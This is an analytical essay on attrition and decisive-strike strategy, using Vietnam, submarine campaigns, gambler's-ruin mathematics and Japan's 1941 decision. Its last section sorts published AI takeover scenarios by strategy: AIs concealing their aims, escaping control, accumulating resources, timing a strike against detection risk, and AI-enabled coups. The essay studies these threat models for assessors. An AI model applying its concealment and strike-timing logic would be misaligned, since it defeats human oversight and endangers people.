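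It is harder to say whether the theory explains American persistence. Few senior officials had expected quick success. In 1965, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara expected that showing the insurgents they were failing in the South would take more than six months, "perhaps a year or two". In 1966, he hoped for clear evidence within 12 to 18 months that the costs of the war were under control. In November 1967, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach described a consensus that the United States would be stronger in a year but would still not have made a decisive breakthrough. These forecasts concern slightly different things, but success did not seem to be getting any closer. With a flat prior, the expected remaining time should have shrunk. The forecasts look more like the 2% row of the table, in which the expected remaining time stays the same.

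They are also what we would expect from officials who were deceiving themselves or the public. Friedman leaves this possibility open, claiming only to show that persistence alone does not prove irrationality. Vietnam is not an independent test of his theory, because he developed it partly from these same documents, which government bodies had selected. The theory is also flexible enough to justify almost any amount of persistence, given a suitable prior, so an assessor should be suspicious of anyone who reveals their prior only after the strategy has failed to work.

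The best evidence against the official optimism was the heavy losses the Communists had already survived. The political scientist John Mueller found that they suffered more than almost any other insurgent movement in history. An assessor who started from the record of earlier insurgencies would gradually have concluded that this opponent was exceptional, and that breaking it might take more than the United States was willing to commit.

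### What the defender can see

A defender usually knows its own losses and reserves better than the attacker does, but it may not know how much more it can lose before it has to give in. If it thinks its breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 rounds, surviving the first 40 should not reassure it, because the chance of breaking in the next round has risen from 1% to 1.7% and it can now expect to last about 30 more rounds, down from 50 at the start. Defenders who take comfort from having held out so far may be mistaking a cumulative process for a repeated one, in which each round is an independent attempt and survival is evidence of toughness.

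In early 1941, Britain was losing ships at a rate of more than 7 million tons a year, over three times as fast as its yards could build them. Winston Churchill's War Cabinet considered this a mortal danger. Hitler nevertheless gave priority to invading the Soviet Union, and in December 1941 Germany diverted 30 U-boats, half the number it could then keep at sea, to the Mediterranean. Pearsall thinks that Germany had come close to starving Britain into defeat and failed to press its advantage. That may be right, but Britain never reached its critical point, so neither side learned how close Britain had been to it.

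Japan's leaders made the opposite mistake. They expected to lose 800,000 tons of shipping in the first year and less in later years, but lost nearly a million and then much more. A Japanese witness told the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey that they had known the fleet was shrinking, but added, "I liked to believe in the statements issued by Japanese imperial headquarters". By late 1943, Japan had nearly a million tons less shipping than its economy needed, yet it fought on for almost two more years. The campaign therefore had at least two critical points. Planners could estimate fairly well when the economy would run short of ships, but nobody could calculate when the government would accept defeat.

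Friedman expected the theory to apply less well to naval war, where commanders can count ships and see who has won a battle. That limit is reasonable for battles between fleets, but in a campaign against merchant shipping, commanders could count every ship and still not know the second critical point.

Attacker and defender can also both believe they are making progress. At Verdun in 1916, France and Germany spent ten months trying to exhaust each other and suffered nearly 750,000 casualties. In the Pacific, the United States was pushing Japan back while Japan was trying to inflict such heavy losses in each advance that the Americans would give up. Each side could reasonably think that every battle brought the other closer to its limit, though it was also getting closer to its own. If two opponents have the same flat prior about both breaking points, the expected remaining length of the war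 falls as they fight, while each side's chance of outlasting the other stays at 50%. Friedman is right that both can become more optimistic about how soon the war will end, but this gives neither a reason to become more confident of winning.

### Indicators to track

The submarine campaigns suggest several measures that are more informative than a running total of damage.

| What to track | American campaign | German campaign |
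|---|---|---|
| Share of losses that the opponent replaces | 27% in 1942, and never more than 44% in a year | 19% in 1941, 65% in 1942, 343% in 1943 |
| The opponent's capacity to replace losses | Japanese steel output fell after 1943 | Time to build a Liberty ship fell from 250 days to 42 |
| Damage done for each unit the attacker loses | At least 120,000 tons per submarine | From 97,000 tons per U-boat in 1942 to 15,000 in 1943 |
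| What the opponent can still do | Japan's main bulk imports halved between 1941 and 1944 | The United States kept supplying the war in Europe |
| Which side gives ground | Japan abandoned one convoy route after another from late 1943 | Germany withdrew its U-boats from the main convoy routes |

Capacity is especially worth watching because it changes before the net rate does. Yield per unit can also give an early warning. In 1942, the U-boats' best year overall, each boat sank only about a tenth as much as each of the few boats Germany had at the start of the war. Total sinkings didn't show how much harder the work had become, because the number of U-boats had grown.

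A campaign that starts doing less damage may be succeeding or failing. U-boats sank less shipping in 1943 because Allied defences were beating them, while American submarines sank less in 1945 because Japan had few ships left. Assessors can only tell these cases apart by looking at what the opponent can still do, so the volume of Japanese imports is a more useful measure than the number of ships sunk.

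An assessor also needs to know who is counting. The captain of the USS *Wahoo*, Dudley Morton, claimed five ships on one patrol, but Japanese records confirmed only three. On the next patrol he claimed eight, and the records showed nine. In 1943 the United States set up the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee to check such claims. Its report, *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947), lists prisoners' reports, captured documents and aerial photographs among its sources. In Vietnam there was no comparable way to check the number of enemy recruits.

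No indicators can show how close an unknown critical point is. Friedman therefore advises spending less time arguing about how long a campaign has lasted and more time on what kind of opponent it faces and which past cases it resembles. American planners expected the occupation of Iraq to resemble those of Germany and Japan after 1945, which had met little armed resistance, and they took nearly four years to recognise how different it was.

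The best protection against continuing a failing campaign indefinitely is to write down in advance what would count as failure. In early 1942, a German planner who accepted Raeder's estimate could have written that the campaign would be in serious trouble if American yards alone began to launch 600,000 tons a month. In September 1942, eight months before Dönitz withdrew, they delivered 93 ships. At about 7,000 tons each, the size of a standard Liberty ship, that was roughly 650,000 tons.

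## Deciding between striking now and accumulating

A German planner who saw American shipyards pass the break-even rate in September 1942 would still have had to decide what Germany should do next. A side that is losing a campaign of attrition can carry on and hope, or it can risk what it has left on a single strike. A side that is winning slowly may be tempted to finish early with a strike it doesn't need. Probability theory gives a clear answer to a simple version of this choice, in which a gambler must reach a target or lose everything.

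### Bold and timid play

Shepp (2009) introduces the problem with a story about a gambler whom the mafia will kill unless he repays a debt. He is in a casino with only part of the money. Anything short of the full debt is worthless, so only the chance of reaching it matters. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how to play in their book *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In their simplest game, red and black, each bet wins or loses the amount staked, and the chance of winning is the same every time.

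Bold play means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Timid play means staking one unit each time. If the chance of winning each bet is below 50%, no strategy beats bold play. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) credits the mathematician Sheldon Ross with showing that timid play is best when the chance is above 50% and stakes must be whole units. At exactly 50%, the two do equally well.

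Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article that borrows the book's title, derives the chance that unit bets will turn x units into a units before the gambler goes broke. This is the classic problem of gambler's ruin. If p is the chance of winning each bet and q the chance of losing it, then, unless the two are equal:

chance of success = [(q ÷ p)ˣ − 1] ÷ [(q ÷ p)ᵃ − 1]

The table applies this to a gambler who has 10 units and needs 20. For larger stakes, the stake itself becomes the unit.

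| Stake per bet | Success at 40% a bet | Success at 50% a bet | Success at 60% a bet | Average total staked at 40% or 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 5 | 31% | 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 1 | 1.7% | 50% | 98.3% | 48 |

The last column explains the others. When each bet has a 40% chance of winning, the gambler loses an average of a fifth of every unit staked. A single bet of 10 units loses 2 on average, leaving 8. Since the gambler must end with either 20 units or nothing, an average of 8 means a 40% chance of success. With unit bets, the gambler stakes about 48 units in total on average, loses nearly 10 of them, and has almost no chance of success. When each bet has a 60% chance of winning, the gambler gains an average of a fifth of every unit staked, so the best strategy is to stake as much as possible in total by making small bets.

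Even a slight disadvantage leads to ruin if the contest goes on long enough. A gambler who has a 49% chance of winning each bet and stakes one unit at a time will turn 10 units into 20 about 40% of the time, which is not much worse than staking all 10 on a single bet. But the same gambler will turn 100 units into 200 only 1.8% of the time.

Bold play can take more than one bet. A gambler with 5 units who needs 20 must win twice in a row, which happens 16% of the time if each bet has a 40% chance of winning. Betting one unit at a time succeeds only 0.2% of the time. Other strategies can do as well as bold play. With 7.5 units and the same target, the gambler can start by staking all of them, or can play boldly to reach 10 units and then stake all 10 on one last bet. Siegrist proves that such strategies are equally good, and here both succeed 25.6% of the time. So even in an unfavourable game,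 building up before striking can be as good as staking everything at the start, provided the build-up is itself bold.

An actor often can't stake everything at once. Schweinsberg reports that staking up to the limit is still best if the limit is a third, a quarter or any other fraction of the target with 1 on top and a whole number below. The table therefore also gives the best possible odds for limits of 5, 2 and 1 when each bet has a 40% chance of winning. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth show in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that staking slightly less can be better under other limits, because the gambler may then need fewer wins to recover from a loss.

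The other known exceptions mostly concern odds and payouts. Bold play remains best in red and black if inflation keeps raising the target, but Chen et al. (2012) note that it is not always best in casinos with different payouts. Dubins found that bold play is not always best when the chance of winning depends on how much money the gambler has. This last exception matters outside casinos because a stronger position usually improves an actor's odds.

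### When a losing side should gamble

The weaker side in a contest can therefore have a good reason to take a large risk. It loses a little on average in each encounter, so its opponent is more likely to win a long contest than a short one. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason. The odds are still bad, and the bold gambler with a 40% chance of winning each bet is ruined more often than not, but the risk is better than near-certain defeat.

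In the casino, a large bet has the same odds as a small one. An assessor of a real contest has to estimate the two separately and compare the odds of a strike with the odds of winning by accumulation. For an actor trying to turn 10 units into 20 one unit at a time, the strike is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds these figures:

| Chance of winning each small encounter | Chance the strike must exceed |
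|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 12% |
| 48% | 31% |
| 60% | 98.3% |

A strike with a 20% chance of success would thus make sense for an actor that wins 45% of small encounters but not for one that wins 48%. A forecaster who knows only that an actor is losing can't tell whether it should strike or accumulate. The last row also shows why a side with a steady advantage should rarely gamble, even on a strike that would probably work.

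### How long to wait before striking

The gambler's odds never change, but a plotter's may improve with preparation. Preparation also takes time, during which someone may discover the plot. Suppose that a strike would have a 20% chance of success today and gains 5 percentage points each year, while each year brings a 10% risk of discovery, which ends the plan. If the actor strikes after t years:

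overall chance of success = (20% + 5% × t) × 0.9ᵗ

The result is 20% for an immediate strike and 24% after two years. It peaks at just under 27% after five or six years and falls back to 24% after ten.

Waiting one more year is worthwhile only if next year's odds, multiplied by the chance of getting there undiscovered, are better than today's. With steady growth, that condition becomes:

today's odds < yearly growth × (1 − discovery risk) ÷ discovery risk

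In the example, the right-hand side is 5% × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 45%. The actor should prepare until its strike has a 45% chance of success and then act, whatever odds it started with. The next table shows the best time to strike, and the overall chance of success, for other rates of growth and discovery. The odds still start at 20% and stop rising at 100%.

| Yearly risk of discovery | Odds grow 2 points a year | Odds grow 5 points a year | Odds grow 10 points a year |
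|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | After 9–10 years: 24% | After 15–16 years: 44% | After 8 years: 66% |
| 10% | Now: 20% | After 5–6 years: 27% | After 7–8 years: 43% |
| 20% | Now: 20% | Now or after 1 year: 20% | After 2–3 years: 26% |
| 30% | Now: 20% | Now: 20% | After 1 year: 21% |

If the odds of success grow by 5 percentage points a year, waiting is worse than striking now when the yearly risk of discovery is above 20%. If that risk is 10%, waiting is worse when the odds grow by less than about 2.2 points a year. If the odds are falling, waiting is worse even with no risk of discovery.

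Misjudging the risk can greatly lower an actor's chance of success. An actor that waits five years because it believes the risk is 10%, when it is really 25%, has an overall chance of about 11%, roughly half what it would have had by striking at once. Misjudging the best date matters much less. In the original example, striking in any year from the third to the ninth gives a chance between 25% and 27%, so even an assessor who knows all the numbers can't predict the year of the strike with much confidence.

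Waiting also adds to the selection effect in the historical record. Of the plans that wait five years, 41% are discovered before launch and 45% of the rest succeed. Counting only launched strikes would therefore give a success rate of 45%, although only 27% of all plans that wait five years succeed.

### What the gambling model leaves out

Unlike a casino, a real opponent can adapt to how the gambler plays. Mathematicians have studied versions of red and black in which two players bet against each other and the odds depend on both bets. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which the disadvantaged player is bold and the favoured one timid. This result depends on the rules of the game, and *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018)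 examines the conditions under which bold play is the best reply to a timid opponent. Still, the equilibrium matches what one would expect in a war, where the weaker side wants one decisive battle and the stronger side has reason to avoid it. A stronger side that understands this can also guard against a desperate strike, making it less likely to succeed.

Ruin is final in the model, but in practice actors sometimes survive a failed strike. If the actor in the waiting example has a 50% chance of surviving a failed strike and can immediately try once more at the same odds, the best time to strike moves from the fifth or sixth year to the fourth, and the overall chance of success rises to 34%.

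A more serious omission is the value of what the actor already has. The gambler in Shepp's story is dead without the full sum, so keeping 10 units is no better than losing them. Most actors still value outcomes that fall short of their goal. Like coup plotters, they need better odds the more they have to lose. If an actor values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and not striking at v, it should strike only if its chance of success is above v%. An actor with a 27% chance should hold back if not striking is worth 30. But v has to include the actor's future prospects, so an actor that expects its position to get much worse may rationally strike while it is still fairly comfortable.

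The two sides can also make a deal. Suppose each holds 10 units, and a fight would destroy 2 of the 20 and give the weaker side a 40% chance of taking the rest. Fighting is then worth 7.2 units on average to the weaker side and 10.8 to the stronger. Both would do better by dividing the 20 units into 8 and 12 without a fight. This works only if the weaker side has some use for 8 units and can trust the stronger side not to try to take more later.

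### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's leaders made this kind of calculation about waiting in 1941. In July, Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands responded by freezing Japanese assets, and Japan lost access to about 80% of its oil. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar monograph on Japanese planning, reports that this came as a complete surprise to the government and the high command. They had misjudged how the United States would respond to one more limited advance.

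Japanese officials disagreed about how long the oil would last but not about the direction of events. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, warned in his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even with strict rationing. According to Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, the chief of the naval staff, Admiral Osami Nagano, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. Japan was also falling behind in ships. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, gives the Japanese navy's forecast of its tonnage as a share of the American total:

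| 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 50% | 30% |

In late October, officials studied whether to put off the war until March 1942. Their report, *Conclusions Reached After Study*, found that delay would help diplomatically, since the war in Europe would probably weaken both Britain and the Soviet Union in East Asia. But delay would hurt militarily. Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by just over 10% in two months, and eleven new air bases were due early in 1942. The report concluded that waiting until March would make an offensive "absolutely impossible" and that the war should begin by early December. That wording looks too strong, because at the recent rate Allied air strength would have grown only about 15% between December and March. However, the planners expected growth to speed up sharply, and they also feared a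 Soviet attack in the spring.

If war was coming anyway, Japan was right to think that its odds would only get worse, which Record calls the logic of preventive war. But calculating whether to wait only compares one strike date with another, and Japan's case for striking in December instead of March was much stronger than its case for going to war at all.

The plan's greatest weakness was that no available strike could end the war. Nagano admitted this on 6 September in his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*. He thought Japan would probably win a decisive naval battle near its own waters, but the United States would then switch to a long war and rely on its industry. Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will to fight. Japan was like a gambler under a stake limit, who can open boldly but must then win many more bets at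 poor odds, because the United States, as the favoured player, could refuse the single large bet. Japan hoped to seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia, defend a ring of islands, and make the war too costly for the Americans to finish.

Even that hope was vague. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo said the government had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate but had "no definite plan" for ending the war. He was on trial for his life, so he had reason to present the war as a reluctant act of self-defence, but this admission reflected badly on him, and it fits what Nagano had said in 1941.

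Whether the gamble was rational depends mainly on how Japan's leaders valued the alternatives. Fumimaro Konoye, prime minister until October, recalls in his memoirs, published by the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, that Nagano compared Japan to a gravely ill patient. The patient would slowly decline without an operation, which would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. In terms of the earlier rule, Nagano was putting v close to zero. Record agrees that Japan's leaders saw little value in peace on American terms, because it would have required them to give up their gains in China and depend on American goodwill for oil. He concludes that they preferred even a lost war to that.

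American officials made the opposite mistake. The oil deadline was public knowledge, and that autumn *Time* magazine wrote that Japan must move before its oil ran out or give up its imperial ambitions. But Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, believed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Acheson was nearly right about the odds, but an actor with a low chance of winning may still attack if it thinks its other choices are almost as bad. An assessor should estimate how the actor values those choices before calling an attack irrational.

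Nagano's comparison still left out the risk that an operation could make the patient worse. If Japan had accepted the American terms, it would have lost its position in China and Indochina. In defeat it lost those as well as Korea, Formosa and, for almost seven years, its independence. Two former prime ministers, Admirals Mitsumasa Yonai and Keisuke Okada, saw the danger. At a meeting on 29 November, they advised against war even if the negotiations failed.

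Japanese leaders gave other options less attention than they deserved. One was to seize only the Dutch East Indies, which had the oil. In *Japan's target*, the historian Akira Iriye tells Rees that this might have made some sense in pure logic, but would have depended on whether Britain or the United States came to help the Dutch. The October report dismissed the idea on the grounds that the three countries would stand together and that American forces in the Philippines could attack the flank of a Japanese advance. The military risk was real, but Record observes that Japanese leaders seem not to have considered how hard it would have been for President Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war over a Dutch or British colony.

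A deal remained possible until very late. In August, Konoye proposed a meeting with Roosevelt, who first suggested Alaska in mid-October but then insisted that the two governments settle the main principles beforehand. At the imperial conference of 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October (University of Virginia Law Library, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*). They later extended the deadline to the end of November. In its last offer, Japan proposed to leave southern Indochina at once in return for oil, normal trade and a free hand in China. Morton notes that the Japanese plan provided for calling off every attack if the talks succeeded, even after the final order.

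China was the main obstacle to a deal, but the shift in power also made one harder to reach. Even if an agreement restored the oil, the Japanese fleet was still forecast to be half the size of the American one in 1943, and Japan would have had to trust the United States not to demand more then. The United States had little reason to trust a Japanese promise to leave China at some unspecified date.

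Waiting can also provide information, a benefit that neither the gambling model nor the calculation of the best year to strike includes. Japan's leaders hoped that Britain's defeat, which depended on Germany, would weaken the American will to fight. The October report noted that German troops had reached the outskirts of Moscow and predicted a German victory over the Soviet Union. The Soviet counter-offensive outside Moscow began on 5 December, two days before Japan attacked. If Japan had waited until March, its military position would have been weaker, but its leaders would have had a much better idea of whether Germany was going to win.

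## Sorting AI takeover scenarios by the strategy they assume

Japan attacked in December 1941 because its leaders expected their odds to get worse every month. In most AI takeover scenarios, the AI's odds improve with time, so it has a reason to wait. The best-known scenarios are mostly about what happens before any attack, and some contain no attack. They differ from the popular picture, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes at the start of *What failure looks like* (2019) as the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI system that takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage. An assessor can sort the scenarios by applying the five tests to each one and noting who the actor is, what accumulates, whether a final stroke follows, and what a single failure would do.

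### Secret preparation and an open strike

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the pattern for later takeover scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, programmers build an AI that can help improve its own design. Once it is better at this than they are, it improves itself until it is a superintelligence, far more capable than people at almost everything. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and real aims while it cooperates with its makers. When it is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly, possibly starting with a strike that removes people's ability to resist.

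This is a build-up and strike. The order of the phases is fixed, and discovery during the secret phase could end the plan, because the makers could still switch the AI off. The scenario assumes that the strike carries little risk. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises Bostrom's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). His list of abilities includes planning well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop.

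Karnofsky's own scenario needs no superintelligence, only a very large number of AIs about as capable as people. It assumes that these AIs coordinate against humanity and leaves the question of why they would for other essays. The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers used for training could then run:

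10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years of work

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies, and they mostly behave well while their numbers grow. They also need at least one place where people can't shut them down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". When they are strong enough, they overpower humanity.

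Until then, most failures do the AIs little harm. Karnofsky expects people to catch some of them misbehaving, but doesn't expect the world to stop using AI as a result. An open revolt before the AIs had a safe headquarters would do them much more harm, because people could attack or shut down the few areas that held most of the servers. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which avoids doomed uprisings but quickly starts fighting when it sees a chance to act together. Officers on the day of a coup face the same coordination problem.

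In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable forms its plans during a single sixteen-hour run on 200,000 chips. If each of its units of thought equals one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version. Sable then escapes the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that makes people more dependent on AI. It can't let everyone die yet, because it needs people to run the power plants and factories. Humanity dies out after Sable has become a superintelligence and no longer needs them.

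In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from the start of the run to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such leaps to the news of 6 August 1945, when the atomic bomb surprised the public. But the bomb followed three years of secret work by more than 100,000 people, so it is a better example of a hidden build-up than of a plan without one. The fast version of the story would also include a build-up, as Sable's abilities grew. It is still the closest of these scenarios to a pure single stroke, because everything that mattered could happen inside a data centre before anyone had time to respond.

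### The attack at the end of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a takeover in much more detail. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the one where the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, the takeover has five steps:

1. In September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 has aims that conflict with the company's. It doesn't try to escape, because as long as it seems trustworthy it will get to design its successor.
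2. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.
3. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials, and in 2028 the government and the armed forces deploy it widely. By the end of that year, factories under AI direction are making a million robots a month.
4. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to merge their aims in a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as part of a peace deal.
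5. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in a surprise attack.

The last step of the takeover, the attack on humans, decides very little. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup, but it judges this too risky because people could probably still "pull the plug". It entrenches itself within the existing political system instead. According to the scenario, that month was probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The attack comes two and a half years later, to clear people out of the way of new factories. By then, everyone already knows that the AIs would win any fight. If the attack failed, Consensus-1 could try again, so the attack is no more a single-stroke strategy than the atomic bombing of Japan was. The takeover is a sequence of steps, each allowing a large accumulation of trust, industry and weapons.

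Consensus-1 waits unusually long before its betrayal because waiting makes success more certain. This fits the earlier calculation of when to strike. If the actor in that example faced only a 1% yearly risk of discovery, its threshold would be far above 100%, so it should wait until its odds stop improving.

The plan is in most danger in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and someone leaks their memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using the system. If two members had voted differently, the scenario would have led to its other ending, in which humans keep control. So getting caught either ends the plan or barely delays it, depending on how the overseers respond.

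Kokotajlo and colleagues have since changed the dates much more than the plot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. By August 2026 the group's forecast dates had moved slightly earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead estimate that real progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. They now think very fast takeoffs, in which AI quickly improves itself to superintelligence, are less likely, because developers must retrain a model before it benefits from new methods. AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

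A slower takeoff makes the strategy riskier for the AI, even if the steps stay the same. In *AI 2027*, only about three months pass between Agent-4's arrival and the last real chance to stop the takeover. If the risk of decisive exposure were 10% each month, the AI would have a 73% chance of getting through those three months. If the same stage took six months, its chance would fall to 53%.

### People who use AI to seize power

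People can also seize power using AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the second in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed only a few leaders, that check would disappear.

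Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a system, which might pass it on to the later systems it helps to build. Or the few people in charge of a leading AI project could keep its most powerful abilities for themselves. The routes to power that Davidson and colleagues describe are different kinds of strategy:

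- In a military coup, the group first gets systems loyal to it into the armed forces, then uses them to seize control. This is a build-up and strike.
- A group could also use AI and robots to build a military force of its own. This is a build-up and strike as well, but the group gathers new strength instead of capturing the state's.
- An elected leader could use AI to weaken courts, elections and other checks one after another. This is close to salami tactics, and it may never need a final stroke.

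AI systems that simply follow orders would also remove much of the uncertainty about who will join a coup, which is one of the main reasons coups collapse. But secret loyalties give the plotters a new weakness, because investigators who find one in a single copy of an AI model have found it in every copy, whereas catching one disloyal officer may leave the others hidden.

### Where the risk lies in a build-up and strike

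In all of these scenarios, any strike follows a build-up, and only the fast version of Sable comes close to skipping the build-up. So people who think of AI takeover as a single strike are mostly remembering the end of a longer plan.

This changes which part of the plan an assessor should examine most closely. In the earlier example of a build-up and strike, nearly all the risk lay in the strike. A patient AI would reverse this. Suppose that it waits until a strike has a 95% chance of success, that this takes five years, and that the risk of discovery is 10% a year:

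chance of success = 0.9⁵ × 0.95 ≈ 56%

The plan fails 44% of the time. People discover it before the strike in 41% of cases, and the strike itself fails in only 3%. An assessor who listed only what could go wrong during the strike would miss most of the ways to stop the plan. This comparison assumes that the AI has time to wait. An AI that expects its makers to replace it next month may have to strike with a much lower chance of success, and the strike would then account for more of the risk of failure.

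### Influence-seekers with no common plan

Unlike the scenarios so far, the one in the second half of *What failure looks like* has no single actor or shared plan. Developers train AI systems by trying many variations and keeping whatever performs well. Some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake, and these will also perform well, because performing well gets them more influence. Testing for good behaviour may not remove them, since they would have the same reason to pass the tests.

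At first such systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. For example, they make money for their owners, or give sensible advice so that people consult them more. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Each failure is a warning, but a response may be expensive and hard to agree on. Christiano adds that if people deal well with the small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them before the final one.

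In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. This changes the systems' incentives, because each can now expect to do better after a collapse than by continuing to behave. He expects the collapse to begin at a vulnerable moment, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly to the shock and make it worse, which causes more systems to fail. A bank run is similar, because no depositor plans it but each has a reason to withdraw once the others do.

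There may be no visible collapse. In another version, military leaders give an order and find that the forces ignore it. They try to respond, but the response depends on the same automated systems. The scenario still depends on force, because the police and the armed forces are largely automated by then. The AI systems therefore already control most of the means of coercion, though they may not need to use them.

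### Accumulation that nobody intends

The scenario in the first half of Christiano's essay doesn't depend on AI systems that seek influence. AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly than goals that they can't. It will be easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what they want. People will notice some of the resulting harm and correct the measures. But as society becomes more complex, they will have to use AI to make the corrections, and it will again pursue something measurable. States that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. People will gradually lose the ability to steer events by reasoning, and they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

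Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI can do what these people did, the institutions have less reason to serve them. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and each decision to replace people with AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. Losses of human influence in one area also speed up losses in others. For instance, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation.

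On most of the tests, these two scenarios look cumulative. The order of the changes matters little, and one reversal, such as a hospital going back to human staff, only lowers the total. But each change makes others more likely, so the changes resemble compounding growth more than a series of separate sinkings. The tests about trying again and alerting the opponent hardly apply, because nobody is trying to reach the total and people have no opponent in the usual sense.

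The word "strategy" therefore fits such an accumulation only loosely. A strategist chooses actions for the sake of the total. An American submarine captain in 1943 might have thought only about the next convoy, but the navy that sent the submarine wanted to cut Japan's supplies. In gradual disempowerment, nobody has the corresponding aim. An assessor can look for three signs of a strategist:

- **Detours.** When someone blocks one route, a strategist looks for another that leads to the same goal. This sign is imperfect, because competition can have the same effect. If one company refuses to automate, a rival may take its customers.
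- **Concealment.** A strategist may hide what the small actions add up to. Companies that replace staff with AI often advertise it.
- **Use of the total.** A strategist can stop accumulating and spend the gains on a strike. If nobody owns the total, nobody can decide to do this.

The third sign is the most informative, but it can change, because an accumulation that nobody intended can become someone's deliberate build-up. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. In *AI 2027*, the government and the armed forces deploy Agent-5 for their own reasons, though Agent-5 encourages them. The same spread of AI through the economy thus appears in scenarios with and without a strategist, so an observer who saw only the spread couldn't tell which kind of scenario was under way.

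### A gradual accumulation that ends in an attack

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a distinction that sounds much like the one between single-stroke and cumulative strategies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh calls it decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence, and accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an unrecoverable collapse.

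The main example of an accumulative scenario is a "perfect storm" set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices have become entry points for criminals, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a coordinated, AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts lead to market crashes and riots, distrust prevents a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

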